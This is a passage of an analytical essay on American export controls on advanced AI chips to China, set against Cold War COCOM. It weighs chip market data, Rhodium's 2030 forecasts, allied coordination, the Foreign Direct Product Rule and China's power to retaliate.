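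Chinese companies have changed suppliers. According to Mint, Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in the first half of 2026 and Nvidia shipped 678,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The bank UBS thinks domestic firms could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025.

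However, the domestic share can rise while China's total number of chips falls. Suppose Chinese companies would buy 100 chips under free trade, 40 of them made in China. If controls cut the foreign chips from 60 to 5 and Chinese manufacturers increase their sales from 40 to 45, the domestic share rises to 90 per cent, but the country has half as many chips.

SMIC's finances give the acceleration argument more support. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* says the controls gave the company a captive market. SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, up from 68.1 per cent in early 2023, and its quarterly profit nearly tripled in a year. But the 68.1 per cent low came a few months after the first American rule, so the rule did not produce a boom by itself. SMIC's co-chief executive said the recent growth came mostly from parts such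 as power-management chips, which AI data centres need in large numbers, not from AI processors. A worldwide AI boom would have increased those orders even without the controls.

The controls have given Chinese chipmakers more customers but made it harder for them to get tools and memory. The extra customers help Huawei less than they would help a firm with unsold chips, because Huawei already cannot make enough to meet demand. For the most advanced chips, the controls have therefore probably slowed China more than they have helped it so far. That could change over time, because profits from captive customers can pay for research that eventually lets China replace foreign equipment.

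### Rhodium's forecasts for 2030

Rhodium Group's two scenarios also show how much depends on Chinese manufacturing. The first, rental through US cloud companies, assumes that President Trump makes a deal with Beijing. The second, strict enforcement, assumes that the administration and Congress both tighten the controls. Rhodium thinks that either policy would be coherent only if it closed the routes through smugglers and unregulated data centres.

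The table shows Chinese computing power, including rented chips, as a percentage of American computing power, calculated from Rhodium's ratios. A sevenfold American lead, for example, appears as 14 per cent.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese growth | 2030, fast Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through US cloud companies | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| Strict enforcement | 8% | 6% | 20% |

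Strict enforcement lowers China's 2030 figure by about 14 percentage points in one case and 13 in the other. Faster growth in Chinese chip-making raises it by about the same amount. In these forecasts, strict American enforcement and faster Chinese manufacturing growth could therefore offset each other by 2030. COCOM's members never had to worry much about Soviet production offsetting their controls, because Soviet industry showed little sign of catching up.

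Rhodium thinks a muddled policy is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of Trump's advisers keep Washington from committing fully to either approach.

Epoch AI's figures on memory make slow growth look more likely until 2028, but Chinese memory production could be many times larger by 2030. ServerNews also reports that Huawei has told customers to expect its next training chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The same article cites an Institute for Progress forecast that American-designed chips would supply about 65 per cent of China's computing power in 2027. This conflicts less with UBS's forecast than it seems to, because UBS forecasts who will supply the processors, while the institute counts the power of all the chips in use, including older and rented ones. Under either forecast, American rules could still affect much of what Chinese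 developers use for at least another year.

### Fewer suppliers, but no committee

The United States and its partners are in a stronger position than COCOM was in one respect, which is that fewer companies supply the technology they want to control. By the mid-1980s, so many firms and dealers sold small computers that nobody could track them. Advanced AI chips have far fewer suppliers. ASML is the only source of EUV machines, TSMC makes most of the best processors, and the high-bandwidth memory that American rules bar from sale to China comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) divides the technology behind AI into eight layers and rates the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing.

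This concentration makes a refusal more effective. When Toshiba Machine first turned down its Soviet customers, they could buy from France instead. If the Dutch government refuses to license an EUV machine, China has no other supplier.

But the governments that control these suppliers have no standing committee like COCOM's. A COCOM decision applied to every member at once, whereas the United States now negotiates with each partner separately. Chinese firms can buy whatever they expect to lose between an American announcement and a partner's rule. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that they stockpiled chips, chemicals and DUV machines in this way. The memory stockpile of 2024 shows how much they can buy during a delay, although they built it before Washington's own rule took effect. Epoch AI thinks it was large enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips.

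The partners' rules also differ. Japan avoids naming China as a target, and it resisted an American request to restrict chemicals, which it exports in large quantities. South Korean firms have reduced their sales of advanced chips to comply with American rules, but their government has passed no export control law aimed at China. When Washington criticised ASML for filling Chinese orders for DUV machines, the Dutch government said it would stay out of the matter. The Trump administration later asked Japan and the Netherlands to stop engineers from Tokyo Electron and ASML from servicing machines already in China. A servicing ban could matter a great deal, because factories cannot run for long without maintaining their machines.

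These governments do not see China in the same way. COCOM's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and crises such as the one over Berlin reminded them of the Soviet threat. Today Japan has a territorial dispute with China and is building up its military. South Korea and Taiwan worry about Chinese economic punishment and about getting caught in a war between China and the United States. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct Chinese threat. Lind and Mastanduno think NATO's concern about China comes largely from China's support for Russia.

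### Control without agreement

Washington fills the gap with the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Suppose a Korean firm wants to sell a chip to a restricted Chinese company. The chip contains no American parts, but the firm designed it with American software and made it on American equipment. If the rule covers that product and buyer, the firm needs an American licence. Emily Kilcrease, an analyst quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, says that virtually no chip can be made without some American tools or design software.

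The United States has gradually claimed authority over more foreign-made equipment. Its rules usually exempt foreign products with very little American content, but in October 2023 it removed this exemption for advanced lithography equipment. In December 2024 it claimed authority over certain foreign chip-making equipment even if the only American item in the plant was one chip. None of its partners has a comparable rule.

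Foreign companies have complied with American chip controls more readily than COCOM's history would suggest. When Reagan applied American law to European pipeline suppliers in 1982, their governments ordered them to deliver anyway, and he backed down within five months. The November 2026 rule removed a way for chip factories to certify for themselves that they could supply Chinese designers without a licence. ChinaTalk reported that TSMC and Samsung then paused some shipments to companies including ByteDance and Baidu. Defiance is harder for a chip factory, which cannot quickly replace its American software and equipment, than it was for John Brown, a pipeline supplier that could ship turbines it had already built.

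The partners may still resent American pressure to restrict exports. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed to its restrictions only "under significant duress". Foreign firms can also design American parts out of their products, as some European firms did in the 1980s. After the United States imposed strict controls on satellite technology, US firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005. Chip manufacturers would find American parts harder to replace, but each new American claim of control over their exports gives them another reason to try.

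The case for controls is stronger than it was under COCOM for as long as China depends on so few suppliers. It is weaker over a longer period because the suppliers' governments do not agree, and Washington is relying on pressure, whereas COCOM's members had at least accepted a common purpose.

### Would a new COCOM help?

Two specialists, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, have proposed reviving the committee as "CoCom's daughter", a body in which technologically advanced democracies would coordinate controls on Russia, China and other authoritarian states. The joint response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine encouraged them. They would also use the new body to punish human rights abuses and protect supply chains.

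Lind and Mastanduno acknowledge that a formal body could harmonise the rules and improve enforcement, but they advise against it. Joining would force governments to choose publicly between the United States and a country on which their economies depend. South Korea might refuse, and Washington would then have to threaten it or accept a large gap in the embargo. They also expect members to disagree if the body pursues aims beyond military security, as COCOM's members did when the United States used controls to punish Soviet behaviour.

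Those objections are stronger against the broad version of the proposal than against a small group of suppliers. A handful of governments could cover most advanced chips, memory and lithography. They could agree privately on a short list of controlled items and bring in their rules on the same day, which would deal with the stockpiling problem. COCOM operated without a treaty because several members did not want to acknowledge it in public. But Taiwan would have to take part in some form, and Beijing would probably object even if the group met privately.

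The United States might not like the terms either. Under COCOM's rules it had to ask its partners before it sold controlled goods, and a similar committee could have blocked its decision to let China buy H200s. The Dutch could reasonably demand such a veto in return for restricting ASML's exports. An American administration that wants to use chips in its bargaining with Beijing would have to give up some of its freedom to do so.

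The partners would also need a reason to stay. The Rhodium Group study that rates the eight layers argues that the United States cannot match China's scale alone, and that Western countries should pool their demand and production. Guaranteed orders from such a group could compensate firms that lose Chinese customers. American aid gave members a similar incentive in COCOM's early years.

### China's power to retaliate

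COCOM's members did at most a tenth of their trade with the Soviet bloc. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The chairman of SK Hynix said of losing the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover". ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, Heffernan reports, even though it cannot sell its best machines there. Washington has recognised the problem by granting waivers that let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix supply some restricted technology to their own factories in China. These waivers resemble COCOM's exceptions but involve much larger businesses.

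China can also withhold goods that other countries need. It supplies most of the world's graphite, antimony, gallium and germanium, and has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to American controls. Goujon and colleagues rate China dominant in critical raw materials, which much of the rest of the supply chain depends on. Beijing has also told South Korea not to export equipment containing Chinese rare earths to American military contractors. This is a form of re-export control, and it puts South Korea under pressure from both China and the United States.

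Chinese retaliation has already changed American policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended its export controls to chip-design software and Nvidia's H20. By August it had reversed both decisions, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. The Soviet Union never had that kind of leverage. COCOM's members loosened their rules mostly because they wanted to sell more or because computers had become too common to control.

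China has since moved to control its own exports of AI technology. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to their catalogue of controlled technologies, most of them related to AI. ChinaTalk (2026) counts 14 that would be banned outright and 26 that would need a licence. The ministries allowed a month for comments but required exporters to register transfers of all 40 technologies immediately.

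A licence would be necessary to export the core technology of a large AI model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. No released Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as many.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Four Chinese models had passed this mark.
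- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or amount of use.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so a developer has a reason to publish a large model before the rules become final. It would also require a licence when a foreign owner takes control of Chinese technology. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new rules, Beijing could use export controls to stop such a purchase, even if the company had left China.

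This draft threatens the United States much less than a shortage of minerals would, because American developers have better models of their own. ChinaTalk describes the rules mainly as a way to protect Chinese intellectual property and state security. They would do more harm to foreign users of free Chinese models, and to the Chinese companies that have won those users by publishing their work.

China's power to retaliate weakens the case for controls more clearly than either of the other two conditions. It increases the harm that controls can do to the United States, and it gives allies that sell a lot to China a reason to cooperate as little as they can. China's mineral restrictions may become less effective the more it uses them, because they encourage buyers to open mines and refineries elsewhere, just as American controls encourage China to make its own chips. Until those alternatives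 exist, Washington has to consider what China might withhold in response to tighter chip controls.
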